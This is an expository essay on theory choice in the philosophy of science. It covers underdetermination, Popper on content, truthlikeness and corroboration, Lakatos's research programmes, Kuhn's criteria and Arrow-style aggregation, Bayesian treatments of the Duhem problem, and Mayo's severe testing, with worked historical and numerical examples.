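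Dyson and colleagues knew that general relativity also predicts a slight reddening of sunlight, and that one astronomer had looked for it and failed to find it. They wrote that if he was right, Einstein's theory would need considerable changes, although its law of gravitation would still be correct for Mercury and for starlight. They also considered whether gas around the Sun might have bent the light, but rejected this because the gas would have had to be impossibly dense. Both questions required judgment, because the eclipse plates alone could not settle them. At the 1922 eclipse, an American team got results that agreed with Dyson's.

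### Theories that nobody has thought of

Philosophers say that evidence underdetermines a choice between theories when it fits more than one of them. In some cases, no possible evidence could settle the choice. Newton believed in absolute space, and Bas van Fraassen pointed out in 1980 that one can add to Newton's mechanics the claim that the solar system is at rest in this space, or that it is moving through this space at any constant speed. All these theories predict the same observable motions.

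The usual reply is to drop absolute speed from the theory, since no prediction depends on it. Laudan and Jarrett Leplin also argued in 1991 that we can't rule out that evidence will someday help, because auxiliary hypotheses change. Once physicists believed in an ether at rest in absolute space, they expected experiments on light to measure the speed that Newton's mechanics leaves undetermined. Laudan thought that underdetermination is harmless in the forms that are true, and that its more dramatic forms are false. Theories aren't all equally reasonable just because people can always hold on to them.

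Kyle Stanford raised a more practical worry in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). Scientists often support a fundamental theory by eliminating the alternatives, which works only if the true theory is among those they considered. Stanford argued that it often isn't, because scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that the evidence of their day supported just as well and that later scientists accepted. One of his examples is Charles Darwin's theory of heredity, in which every part of a parent's body sends out particles that form the corresponding part of the child. Stanford argued that Darwin did not consider the alternative that parent and child resemble each other because both developed from the same hereditary material. He concluded that there are probably serious alternatives to today's fundamental theories that nobody has thought of.

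One reply is that science now has far more people looking for alternatives. Stanford doubts that this helps, because peer review and competition for grants discourage unorthodox ideas.

Another is that new theories often keep the successful parts of old ones. Worrall's example is Fresnel's equations for how much light a surface reflects. Fresnel derived them from a theory of the ether, but they also follow from Maxwell's theory, so physicists kept the equations when they abandoned the ether. Stanford answers that we can tell which parts were worth keeping only after the old theory has been replaced. This is a good answer to anyone who claims to know already which parts of a current theory are true.

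Stanford's argument has less force against the results of experiments, because it concerns explanations, where scientists may easily have missed a possibility. Light either travels more slowly in water than in air or it doesn't, and starlight grazing the Sun bends by some definite angle. Measurements can be wrong too, but people can repeat them. Radio astronomers have measured the bending far more accurately than it was measured in 1919, by observing quasars as they pass behind the Sun. Any new theory of gravity will have to predict a bending of about 1.75 arcseconds.

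## What makes one theory better than another when neither is refuted?

Several theories of gravity could predict that the Sun bends starlight by about 1.75 arcseconds, and physicists would still have to choose which to work with. Popper advised preferring the theory that rules out the most, provided it has survived tests that could have refuted it. A vague theory therefore isn't preferable merely because nobody has refuted it.

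### Why Popper preferred bold theories

Popper called the class of a theory's potential falsifiers its empirical content. One theory has more content than another if it rules out every basic statement the other does, and some others. He illustrated this with four claims about orbits, using the fact that a circle is a special kind of ellipse.

| Claim | What would refute it |
| --- | --- |
| All heavenly bodies orbit in circles | Any orbit that is not a circle |
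| All planets orbit in circles | A planet's orbit that is not a circle |
| All heavenly bodies orbit in ellipses | Any orbit that is not an ellipse |
| All planets orbit in ellipses | A planet's orbit that is not an ellipse |

The claim that all heavenly bodies orbit in circles has the most content, and it implies the other three. The claim that all planets orbit in ellipses has the least. The remaining two, "all planets orbit in circles" and "all heavenly bodies orbit in ellipses", can't be ranked against each other by content. Of these two, a planet on a long ellipse would refute only the first, and a moon on an egg-shaped path would refute only the second.

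The boldest of these claims is false, as Johannes Kepler found when he studied Mars. But Popper thought Kepler succeeded partly because he started with circles, which are easier to refute than ellipses. Three points determine a circle, so four observations can be enough to refute a circular orbit, while an ellipse takes five points to determine, so refuting an elliptical orbit takes at least six.

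The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many social scientists think the more probable of two theories is the better one. Popper disagreed because he preferred theories that rule out more, and these are less probable. Suppose that rain on Friday and a dry Saturday each have a probability of ½, independently of each other. The forecast "rain on Friday and a dry Saturday" has a probability of only ¼, but it rules out more than a forecast for one day, since the weather on either day could refute it. In general, if theory T₂ implies theory T₁, then P(T₂) ≤ P(T₁). Someone who wanted only to be right could forecast that it will either rain or not rain, which is certain to be true but rules out nothing.

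Scientists should look for bold theories and then try to refute them. Popper's preference applies to the theories that survive, so it doesn't mean that scientists should believe whatever is least likely.

It is also easy to give a theory more content. Anyone can add to Newton's theory the claim that a certain lake contains exactly ten thousand fish, and the combination will have passed every test that Newton's theory has passed. Popper could reply that nobody has tested the part about the fish. He has more trouble with Maxwell's objection in *Karl Popper, Science and Enlightenment* (2017) that one can always construct a patchwork theory that fits the data better than the accepted one. In 1900, a physicist could have proposed that Newton's law holds everywhere except for Mercury, whose perihelion moves an extra 43 arcseconds a century. This theory would have ruled out about as much as Newton's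 and fitted the observations better, but no physicist would have taken it seriously. Maxwell concludes that physicists assume, without evidence, that the universe is not a patchwork, and that they ought to state this assumption openly and criticize it.

Popper had partly anticipated Maxwell. In 1963 he added the requirement that a new theory should start from a simple and powerful unifying idea, though he admitted this was vague. Maxwell is right that content and survival alone don't exclude the patchwork, but another reason to avoid it assumes less about the universe. If a single law covers Mercury, the Moon and falling apples, a failure in any of these cases counts against the whole law. In the patchwork, the special clause for Mercury could fail without affecting anything else.

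### Can a false theory be close to the truth?

A theory that has survived every test so far may still be false. Einstein thought general relativity was a better approximation than Newton's theory, but not the final truth. Popper wanted to be able to say such things "with a good conscience" (quoted in Johansson 2016, *In Defense of the Notion of Truthlikeness*), and in *Conjectures and Refutations* he proposed a definition of truthlikeness that he hoped would allow it.

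Karl Popper divided a theory's consequences into true and false ones. By his definition, theory B is closer to the truth than theory A if B has all of A's true consequences, has no false consequences that A lacks, and either implies a further truth or avoids one of A's falsehoods.

In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that, under this definition, no false theory can be closer to the truth than another theory. Suppose B is false but closer to the truth than A. Then B has some false consequence f, which A must also imply. B might do better than A in two ways.

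- B implies a truth t that A does not imply. Then B also implies "f and t", which is false because f is. By the definition A must imply it as well, so A implies t after all.
- A implies a falsehood g that B does not imply. Then A also implies "either f is false or g is true", which is true because f is false. By the definition B must imply it as well. But B implies f, so B implies g after all.

Popper's definition of closeness to the truth cannot rank two false theories, because adding a truth to a false theory also adds a falsehood, and removing a falsehood also removes a truth. For example, the solar system has eight planets, so "there are nine" looks closer to the truth than "there are twenty". But "there are twenty" implies the true statement "there are either eight or twenty", which "there are nine" does not imply, so the definition does not rank them.

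Popper admitted the mistake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he suggested that logic alone might not solve the problem and that one might have to compare theories relative to particular problems. He said the idea could still guide scientists without a formal definition.

PhilArchive divides later proposals into three approaches. Defenders of the content approach, including Miller, still compare how much theories imply. Defenders of the consequence approach count only relevant consequences. For example, the claim that there are twenty planets implies that there are either eight or twenty, but they exclude this consequence because the implication would hold with any other number in place of "eight".

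On the likeness approach, which Tichý helped to start, a theory is close to the truth if the world it describes resembles the real one. Suppose today is hot, rainy and windy. A forecast of "cool, rainy and windy" makes one mistake, and "cool, dry and still" makes three. Miller objected that the number of mistakes depends on the choice of words. Call the weather Minnesotan if it is either hot and rainy or cool and dry, and Arizonan if it is either hot and windy or cool and still. Then today is hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan.

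| Forecast | Mistakes about hot, rainy, windy | Mistakes about hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cool, rainy and windy | 1 | 3 |
| Cool, dry and still | 3 | 1 |

Logic doesn't show which concepts are silly, so we can't solve the problem by calling "Minnesotan" a silly concept. Scientists have also sometimes had to replace natural-looking concepts with strange ones. Popper's suggestion to compare theories on particular problems seems the best solution. Someone planning to sail can ask which forecast was better about the wind, and a physicist can ask which theory gives a better figure for the bending of starlight or the motion of Mercury. Einstein's theory is closer than Newton's on both. This is less than Popper wanted, since it compares theories only on the quantities people choose to ask about, but it covers most of what scientists mean when they call a theory a good approximation.

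### Lakatos and the return of a comet

Lakatos thought Popper's account still gave too much importance to refuting single theories. A refutation depends on decisions about which reports to accept, which improbable results to exclude and which assumption to blame. A mistake in any of these decisions could lead scientists to reject a true theory.

In a paper in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970), Lakatos proposed judging a whole series of theories, which he called a research programme. The theories in a programme share a hard core, a few principles that its supporters agree not to blame for failed predictions. In Newton's programme, these were the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. When a prediction fails, scientists instead change the auxiliary hypotheses, which Lakatos called the protective belt.

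They may also change the belt before anything has failed, because they know from the start that parts of it are false. Maxwell lists some early assumptions from Lakatos's example: each planet's mass is concentrated at a point, the Sun does not move, the planets don't attract one another and there are no tides. All of these contradict Newton's laws. Nobody would have been surprised by an observation that conflicted with such a crude model, and there was little point in severe tests until astronomers had worked out a better one.

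Because refutations can be unsurprising, Lakatos judged a research programme by its successes. It is progressive if its successive theories make novel predictions and at least some of these turn out to be correct. It is degenerating if its supporters only adjust its auxiliary hypotheses to fit facts that others have discovered.

Edmond Halley's comet was one of his examples. Halley used Newton's theory to calculate the orbits of the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682. The orbits were so similar that he took the three comets to be one, and in 1705 he predicted that it would return in 1758. The two intervals between the earlier appearances differed by more than a year, which he attributed to Jupiter's gravity.

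In 1758, sixteen years after Halley's death, Alexis Clairaut dropped the assumption that other bodies could be ignored. With help from Nicole-Reine Lepaute and Jérôme Lalande, he calculated that Jupiter and Saturn would delay the comet by 618 days, so it would pass closest to the Sun in mid-April 1759, give or take a month. Johann Palitzsch, a farmer near Dresden, saw the comet on Christmas night 1758, and it passed closest to the Sun on 13 March 1759. No rival theory had given anyone a reason to expect a comet that winter. Dropping the assumption, which belonged to the theory's protective belt, also made the prediction more exact rather than excusing a failure.

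By contrast, Lakatos said that Marxism had never successfully predicted a surprising new fact. Marxists had expected the first socialist revolution to take place in the most industrialized countries, and explained afterwards why it had happened in Russia.

At first Lakatos counted a fact as novel only if it was improbable, or even impossible, given what people already believed. By that standard, Mercury's motion would not have counted in favour of Einstein, because astronomers had known about it for half a century. Elie Zahar, a colleague of Lakatos, proposed in 1973 that what matters is whether the scientist used the fact to construct the theory. This seems right, because Einstein had no constant he could adjust to fit Mercury's motion, so his theory ran the same risk of getting it wrong as if nobody had yet measured it.

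Paul Feyerabend, a friend and persistent critic of Lakatos, objected that a programme that is doing badly may recover. If scientists may wait for a recovery, he asked, why shouldn't they wait a little longer? Without a time limit, Lakatos's standard never requires scientists to give up a programme, and any time limit would be arbitrary.

Lakatos himself had described a long wait of this kind. In 1815 the chemist William Prout suggested that the atoms of every element are made of hydrogen, so that all atomic weights should be whole multiples of hydrogen's. Chlorine's weight came out at about 35.5, and more careful measurements did not bring it closer to a whole number. A century later, scientists discovered that chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom with weights close to 35 and 37, in proportions of about 76 to 24:

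0.76 × 35 + 0.24 × 37 ≈ 35.5.

Lakatos answered that he was not telling scientists when to abandon a research programme. He held that they can rationally stay with a degenerating programme, even after a rival has overtaken it, as long as they admit how badly it has done. He added that journals may refuse to publish their work and foundations may refuse to fund it. Feyerabend replied that Lakatos was an anarchist in disguise, because a standard that permits every choice is not a standard.

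Feyerabend exaggerated, because a person can know that a theory is unlikely to succeed and still have reasons to work on it. A young chemist in 1880 might have worked on Prout's idea precisely because few others did. Lakatos's standard would have helped her see that the idea was in trouble, and helped the people funding chemistry see that they shouldn't put all their money into it. The standard sets no deadline, but scientists can set their own, as Halley did when he predicted the year of a comet's return more than half a century ahead.

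### Copernicus, Ptolemy and Kuhn's five criteria

Successful prediction is one of several virtues scientists look for in a theory. In *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977), the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn listed five, which he called "the shared basis for theory choice".

- Accuracy: the theory's consequences agree with existing observations.
- Consistency: the theory does not contradict itself or other accepted theories.
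- Scope: it explains more than the facts it was designed to explain.
- Simplicity: it brings order to phenomena that would otherwise seem unrelated.
- Fruitfulness: it leads to new phenomena, or to unnoticed connections between known ones.

When critics accused Kuhn of making the choice between theories a matter of mob psychology, he insisted that he agreed with the traditional list of criteria. But he thought that scientists who share these criteria can still disagree, because they may apply a criterion differently or give the criteria different weights. The choice between Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy and Copernicus's Sun-centred system shows both kinds of disagreement.

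| Criterion | The two systems in the late sixteenth century | Better system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | They predicted the planets' positions about equally well | Neither |
| Consistency | Accepted physics explained falling stones by a central, motionless Earth | Ptolemy's |
| Simplicity of calculation | Predicting a planet's position took about as much work in either | Neither |
| Simplicity of the basic picture | To explain why planets sometimes move backwards, Ptolemy needed two circles for each planet and Copernicus one | Copernicus's |
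| Scope | Only Copernicus's system fixed the planets' relative distances | Copernicus's |

The distances follow from simple geometry. If Venus circles the Sun and never appears more than 47° from it, its distance from the Sun is sin 47° ≈ 0.73 times the Earth's (the modern figure is 0.72). In Ptolemy's system, astronomers could scale all of a planet's circles up or down together without changing where the planet appeared in the sky, so they needed a further assumption to calculate its distance. Fruitfulness was harder to judge at the time, because Galileo did not see the phases of Venus until 1610.

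Boyer-Kassem (2026), in *Theory choice with ordinal grading*, shows that the choice between theories can depend on how the criteria are weighted. He imagines an astronomer who grades Ptolemy's and Copernicus's systems for accuracy, consistency and simplicity. Ptolemy's gets Good, Good and Fair, and Copernicus's gets Good, Bad and Very Good. The astronomer prefers the system with the higher middle grade and breaks a tie by choosing the one whose other grades are closer together. Both middle grades are Good, so Ptolemy's system wins on the tie-break. If the astronomer counts simplicity twice, Ptolemy's system has two Goods and two Fairs, while Copernicus's has two Very Goods, a Good and a Bad. Copernicus's system now wins because the middle of its list is higher, though neither weighting involves a mistake about astronomy.

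Kuhn thought science benefits when scientists weigh the criteria for a good theory differently. If they all used the same weights, either nobody would work on a new theory while it was still weak, or everybody would abandon the old one too soon.

Even if this is true, some weights may be more reasonable than others. Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, mentions Ernan McMullin's view that scientists want accuracy for its own sake and the other virtues only as signs of accuracy. If McMullin is right, the weight that simplicity deserves in a field is partly a factual question, because people can check how often the simpler theories in that field later proved more accurate.

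### Does any rule for combining the criteria work?

Kuhn concluded that there are many acceptable rules for combining the criteria and no neutral way to choose among them. Okasha argues that there may be no acceptable rule at all. He compares the criteria to voters and the theories to candidates. We can rank theories separately by accuracy, simplicity and each of the other criteria, then look for a rule that combines these rankings into an overall one. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule meets four modest conditions when there are at least three candidates. For theories, the conditions are as follows.

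- The rule produces an overall ranking however the theories compare on each criterion.
- If one theory is better than another on every criterion, it ranks higher overall.
- The overall order of two theories depends only on how those two compare on each criterion, and not on where a third theory comes.
- No criterion is a dictator, meaning that a theory which is better on that criterion always ranks higher overall.

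Majority voting seems a natural rule, and an example with three theories shows what goes wrong with it.

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Simplicity | B | C | A |
| Scope | C | A | B |

Theory A is better than theory B on accuracy and scope, B is better than theory C on accuracy and simplicity, and C is better than A on simplicity and scope. Whichever theory a scientist picks, another is better on two of the three criteria, so there is no best theory.

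She could try giving two points for each first place and one for each second. In the example each theory gets three points, so all three tie. But suppose she has misjudged C, and it is really the least simple of the three. Then A moves up to second place for simplicity and gets four points to B's three. She now prefers A to B, although she has learned nothing about either. This breaks the condition about third theories.

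Okasha objects that, because data contain errors, accuracy should not always decide between theories with simplicity used only to break ties, as a strict empiricist might propose. A sufficiently complicated curve will pass through all of ten slightly inaccurate measurements, but it will usually predict the eleventh worse than a straight line that narrowly misses most of them. So even a scientist who cares only about accuracy has a reason not to choose whichever theory best fits the existing data.

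Arrow's result does not apply to a choice between two theories, where majority voting works well. Kuhn's own examples were choices between two theories. But a researcher who finds that two things are correlated has at least three explanations to consider, since either may cause the other or something else may cause both. Climate scientists also compare many models at once.

Okasha's main solution comes from another economist, Amartya Sen, who pointed out that Arrow's voters supply very little information. A ranking shows that A is more accurate than B but not by how much. The solution requires both measuring the size of the differences and comparing a gain in accuracy with a loss of simplicity. Percentages can make this comparison possible if each criterion has a scale with a natural zero and no negative scores. Suppose the three theories have these scores.

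| Theory | Accuracy | Simplicity | Scope | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 9 | 4 | 4 | 144 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 3 | 108 |
| C | 2 | 5 | 5 | 50 |

The order on each criterion is the same as before, but multiplying the scores now gives a clear winner. A is 50% more accurate than B, and B is 50% simpler than A, so these differences cancel, and A wins because of its greater scope. Doubling every theory's simplicity score, by changing the unit for example, would not affect the overall order.

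But a scientist doesn't have to multiply the scores in this way. If she squares the simplicity scores to give them more weight, A gets 576 and B gets 648, so B wins. Okasha acknowledges that richer information lets scientists escape Arrow's problem but leaves them with Kuhn's, where there are many acceptable rules and no way to single out one.

Jacob Stegenga objected that scientists rarely have scores like these. Few people would claim to know that one theory is 50% more fruitful than another. Okasha (2015), in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, largely agrees, and says he never claimed that this solution always works. Boyer-Kassem's grades require less precise judgments. An astronomer only has to judge a system "very good" for simplicity and "bad" for consistency, as referees already do with grant applications, and Arrow's result does not apply to grades. However, the grades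 must mean the same thing for every criterion, and it is not obvious what makes a "good" in simplicity equal to a "good" in accuracy.

Michael Morreau challenges Arrow's first condition instead. New data can change which of two theories is more accurate, but if Copernicus's system is simpler than Ptolemy's, no discovery about the planets could have changed that. So a rule doesn't have to cover every possible combination of rankings. *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope* (Morreau 2013) gives an artificial example with seven theories and two criteria, accuracy and simplicity. Seven theories can be ranked in 47,293 ways, allowing for ties, so two criteria give 47,293² combinations, more than two billion, of which at most 511 can occur in the example.

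Okasha accepts the point about simplicity but doesn't think it removes the danger, because mathematicians have proved results like Arrow's for much smaller sets of combinations. Morreau proves one that applies to parts of his own artificial example. John Weymark studied the case of two criteria, one of them fixed, with no ties. He found that an acceptable rule can exist, but that among any three theories, one criterion alone will settle the order of at least one pair.

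Morreau's reply also does not remove the original cycle. Even if the simplicity and scope of A, B and C are fixed, the data could still order them A, B, C for accuracy, and majority voting would then fail as before. He shows that some other rule may still work.

Scientists need a rule for weighing criteria only while the criteria conflict. An astronomer in 1580 had to decide how much weight to give the simplicity of the Sun-centred system. By 1700, Kepler's ellipses had made Sun-centred predictions much more accurate than Ptolemy's, and Newton had supplied a physics in which the Earth could move, so Ptolemy's system had no remaining advantage.

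## How much does a test result count for or against a theory?

Astronomers in 1700 could see without a formula that the evidence favoured the Sun-centred system. A coin that lands heads 5,120 times in 10,000 tosses, which is 2.4 standard deviations above the average for a fair coin, is harder to interpret. Popper proposed a measure of how well a theory has stood up to its tests. Bayesians calculate how confident a person should be in a theory after seeing the evidence. Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, measures how likely a test was to expose a claim if the claim was false.

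### Popper's degree of corroboration

In 1954 Popper published a formula for the degree to which evidence e corroborates a hypothesis h:

C(h,e) = [p(e|h) − p(e)] / [p(e|h) − p(e and h) + p(e)].

Here p(e|h) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, p(e) is its probability given only what people already know, and p(e and h) is the probability that the evidence and the hypothesis are both true. The numerator is the amount by which h makes e more probable, and the denominator keeps the result between −1 and 1.

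Suppose that h implies e, so p(e|h) = 1, and that h had a probability of 0.001 beforehand, so p(e and h) = 0.001. If the prediction was risky, with p(e) = 0.01, and it comes true, then

C = (1 − 0.01)/(1 − 0.001 + 0.01) = 0.99/1.009 ≈ 0.98.

If it was safe, with p(e) = 0.9, then

C = (1 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.001 + 0.9) = 0.1/1.899 ≈ 0.05.

A failed prediction gives C = −1 in both cases. For any hypothesis h, C can be at most 1 − p(h). Bold theories rule out more, so they have a lower p(h) and can score higher. The forecast that it will either rain or not rain has p(h) = 1, so it can't score above 0.

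Popper used the example of a die to argue that C is not a probability. Suppose someone learns only that the next throw will be even, and considers two claims about that throw.

| Claim | Probability before | Probability after | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It will be a six | 1/6 | 1/3 | +0.38 |
| It will not be a six | 5/6 | 2/3 | −0.18 |

The evidence supports the first claim and counts against the second, yet the second is still twice as probable. Popper concluded that a claim's probability given the evidence can't measure how much the evidence supports it. He also thought that every universal law has a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise. C can still measure support in that case, and with p(h) = 0 the risky prediction above would again give about 0.98.

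The value of p(e) depends on what people already believe. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Einstein's prediction about starlight was risky because Newtonian physics made it highly improbable. This dependence on existing beliefs causes trouble when the evidence is old. Astronomers already knew about Mercury's motion in 1915, so its probability was close to 1, and C would be close to zero however well Einstein's theory explained it. To avoid this, one has to ask how probable the motion would have seemed if nobody had measured it. Bayesians have the same difficulty with old evidence.

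Adding an irrelevant claim to h, such as the one about ten thousand fish in the lake, also lowers C very little. If that claim has a probability of one in a thousand, C falls only from 0.981 to 0.980.

Popper did not think the formula was enough by itself. Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, quotes his warning that we "shall simply deceive ourselves" if we treat a formal measure such as C as the degree of corroboration without asking how stringent the tests of the hypothesis were. Popper denied that this stringency could be fully formalized. So C gives a number for the result of a severe test, but scientists have to judge separately whether the test was severe.

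### Bayes' theorem and the speeding Moon

The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.9 is the same as odds of 9 to 1. In this form, Bayes' theorem says

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

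The second of these probabilities depends on what else might be true, as the coin shows. With 5,120 heads in 10,000 tosses:

- If the only alternative to a fair coin is one that lands heads 51.2% of the time, the result favours the biased coin by about 18 to 1.
- If the only alternative lands heads 55% of the time, the result favours the fair coin by more than 200 billion to 1.
- If the alternative is that the coin has some unknown bias, with every percentage from 0 to 100 equally likely, the result favours the fair coin by between 4 and 5 to 1.

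The philosopher Jon Dorling used Bayes' theorem on the Duhem problem of which assumption to blame for a failed prediction. His example was the Moon, which seems to speed up very slightly over the centuries. Laplace announced that Newton's theory explained this, and astronomers considered it a triumph. Then the astronomer John Couch Adams found a mistake in Laplace's mathematics, and the corrected theory accounted for only about half of the effect. Dorling (1982, *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*) points out that the same observation had turned from a success into a failure, but astronomers treated the failure as a minor embarrassment.

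Let T be the relevant part of Newton's theory, and let H be the auxiliary hypothesis that the tides and other influences on the Earth's rotation are too weak to matter. If the Earth turns more slowly, days become longer and the Moon seems to speed up. Dorling supposed that an astronomer of the time gave T a probability of 0.9 and H a probability of 0.6, independently of each other. The table shows how these probabilities change when the astronomer learns of the anomaly.

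| Case | Probability before | Probability of the anomaly in this case | Product | Probability after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T and H both true | 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only T true | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.01800 | 0.897 |
| Only H true | 0.06 | 0.001 | 0.00006 | 0.003 |
| Both false | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.00200 | 0.100 |

Dividing each product by their sum, 0.02006, gives the last column. The probability of Newton's theory falls only from 0.9 to 0.897, which agrees with Dorling's figure of 89.7%. The probability of the auxiliary hypothesis falls from 0.6 to 0.003. The anomaly multiplies the odds on T by 100/103 and the odds on H by 1/500.

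Dorling chose 0.05 as the chance that an unknown influence would produce an effect of about the right size and in the right direction. He set the figure of 0.001 at a fiftieth of this, because he estimated that only about 2% of an astronomer's confidence in rivals to Newton's theory would have gone to rivals that could explain such an effect. The result depends on the 2% estimate but not on the 0.05, which multiplies every term and cancels.

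| T before | H before | How well T's rivals explain the anomaly if H is true | T after | H after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | One-fiftieth as well as a false H would | 0.897 | 0.003 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | One-fiftieth as well | 0.75 | 0.165 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | One-fiftieth as well | 0.56 | 0.067 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | Equally well | 0.13 | 0.78 |

In the third row, H starts out more probable than T but still takes nearly all the blame, because the anomaly is as hard to explain on T's rivals as it is on T. In the last row, the rivals explain the anomaly easily, as in a crucial test, and the blame moves to T. Dorling thought this explained why physicists can often reasonably keep a theory after a failed prediction, while social scientists usually can't. Marx predicted that workers would become poorer under capitalism. They became richer, as almost every rival theory had led people to expect,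 so the failure severely damaged Marx's theory.

By the same reasoning, a successful prediction can count against a theory. Dorling imagines a subject in a well-run experiment on extrasensory perception who correctly guesses every one of a thousand playing cards. Believers say that this ability is easily disturbed, so they should not expect a perfect score. Cheating would explain such a score much better, so the result would make extrasensory perception less probable.

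### Can a Bayesian choose the answer in advance?

Mayo (1996), in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, calls this kind of calculation a homework problem, in which the student knows which hypothesis scientists blamed and has to find probabilities that justify that choice. Swapping the probabilities of T and H gives the opposite conclusion by the same theorem, so in her view the Duhem problem becomes the problem of justifying the probabilities. John Earman, who is more sympathetic to Bayesians, also thought Dorling had represented the problem well but not solved it.

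Dorling had already argued in 1982 that his conclusion does not depend much on the exact figures, and for the Moon he seems to be right. Even if half of the confidence in Newton's rivals went to theories that could explain the anomaly, confidence in Newton's theory (T) would fall only to 0.84, while confidence in the auxiliary hypothesis (H) would fall to 0.07. No reasonable inputs for an astronomer of 1860 would make the anomaly count mainly against Newton's theory. But for someone who began with 0.6 for T and 0.9 for H, the same change would make it count mainly against T, leaving T at 0.21 and H at 0.64.

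Michael Strevens tried in 2001 to reduce the number of inputs. He considered cases in which an anomaly bears on T only by showing that T and H are not both true. If they are independent, then

p(T after) = p(T)(1 − p(H)) / (1 − p(T)p(H)),

and the formula for H is the same with the letters exchanged. Nobody has to estimate how well unknown rivals would explain the anomaly, and the less probable of the two hypotheses always takes more of the blame. With Dorling's 0.9 and 0.6, T falls to 0.36/0.46 ≈ 0.78 and H to 0.06/0.46 ≈ 0.13.

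Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman replied in 2005 that Strevens's simplifying condition is much stronger than it looks, and Strevens defended it the same year. The table above supports the critics. Strevens's formula covers the case in the last row, but the row before it has the same starting probabilities and the opposite result. To know which row applies, we have to estimate how well T's rivals explain the anomaly, and the formula was supposed to make that estimate unnecessary.

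That estimate is hardest for theories that nobody has thought of yet. Wesley Salmon, who wanted to keep Bayes' theorem, called the probability of the evidence given all the alternatives to a theory "utterly intractable", because estimating it would mean predicting the future of science. He proposed comparing two stated theories instead:

p(T₁|e)/p(T₂|e) = [p(T₁)/p(T₂)] × [p(e|T₁)/p(e|T₂)].

The unknown theories cancel out of this ratio. It shows which of the two theories the evidence favours, but not whether either is probable. Kuhn had already objected that scientists who use the same theorem with different starting probabilities can prefer different theories. But they can agree on the second ratio, which shows how much each scientist should change their relative confidence in the theories.

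Mayo would test H separately, without relying on opinions about Newton. She thinks that the anomaly alone did not show that H was false, and that astronomers had too little evidence for H to count the anomaly against T. This seems too cautious if almost no rival could explain the anomaly, since the best explanation available was then that H was false. But she is right that scientists go on to test H separately. In the 1860s Charles-Eugène Delaunay suggested that the tides slow the Earth's rotation, and astronomers have since confirmed this from records of ancient eclipses. The physicists who investigated OPERA's early neutrinos also strongly suspected at first that some auxiliary hypothesis was false, but they could identify which one only after they had examined the cable.

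### How severe was the test?

According to Mayo, a claim has passed a severe test if it agrees with the data and the test would probably have produced a worse agreement if the claim were false. The severity is the second probability. Mayo's *First Look at N-P Methods as Severe Tests* (2025) explains this with an imaginary accident at a water plant. Engineers have repaired the cooling system, which is supposed to keep the average temperature of the discharged water at or below 150 degrees Fahrenheit. They take 100 measurements at random times. Single measurements vary with a standard deviation of 10 degrees, so the average of 100 varies with a standard deviation of

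10/√100 = 1 degree.

The average is 152. If the true mean were 150, the probability of an average below 152 would be 0.977, since 152 is two standard deviations higher. If the true mean were below 150, that probability would be even greater. The claim that the water is too hot, with a true mean above 150, has therefore passed with a severity of 0.977. The same calculation gives lower severities for stronger claims.

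| Claim about the true mean | Standard deviations between the claimed limit and 152 | Severity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It exceeds 150 | 2 | 0.977 |
| It exceeds 151 | 1 | 0.841 |
| It exceeds 152 | 0 | 0.500 |
| It exceeds 153 | −1 | 0.159 |

So there is good evidence that the water is too hot, but not that it is three degrees too hot. (In *Call for reader replacements! First Look at N-P Methods as Severe Tests* (2024), Mayo admits that she is unhappy with the example, because the more serious mistake here would be to miss a rise in temperature. She keeps the numbers.)

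The method is also useful when a test finds nothing. Suppose the average had been 151, too low by the usual standards to reject the hypothesis that the true mean is 150 or less. This result would be weak evidence that the water is safe, because if the true mean were just above 150, the engineers would get an average above 151 only 16% of the time. The claim that the true mean is at most 150 therefore passes with a severity of only 0.16, while the claim that it is at most 153 passes with a severity of 0.977.

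Severity depends on both the data and how people collected and selected them. Suppose the plant has twenty outlets, all with a true mean of 150, and an inspector measures them all but reports only the hottest, which averaged 152. The probability that every average is below 152 is 0.977²⁰ ≈ 0.63, so the claim that this outlet's mean exceeds 150 has a severity of 0.63, rather than the 0.977 it would have if the inspector had measured only that outlet. A Bayes factor, the likelihood ratio that many Bayesians use to test hypotheses, is the same for that outlet however the inspector picked it. Mayo thinks this is why Bayes factors give too little protection against researchers who try many hypotheses and publish the one that worked. A Bayesian can answer that she would start with a low probability for a claim someone found by searching through the data, but then the protection comes from her starting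 probability and not from the Bayes factor.

Mayo also objects that a likelihood ratio may compare only two of many possibilities. One white swan refutes "all swans are black" and so favours "90% of swans are white" over it by an infinite ratio, but it is almost no evidence that the figure is 90%. Similarly, an average of 152 degrees is between four and five times more probable with a true mean of 153 than with one of 150. But it is poor evidence that the mean is 153, because a mean of 152 fits better than either.

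The psychologists and philosophers Noah van Dongen, Jan Sprenger and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers objected in 2023 that the severity of the claim "the true mean exceeds 153" would be the same if the water's normal temperature were 100 degrees. Mayo replies that an average of 152 would then be fifty standard deviations too high, so the engineers would suspect the thermometer.

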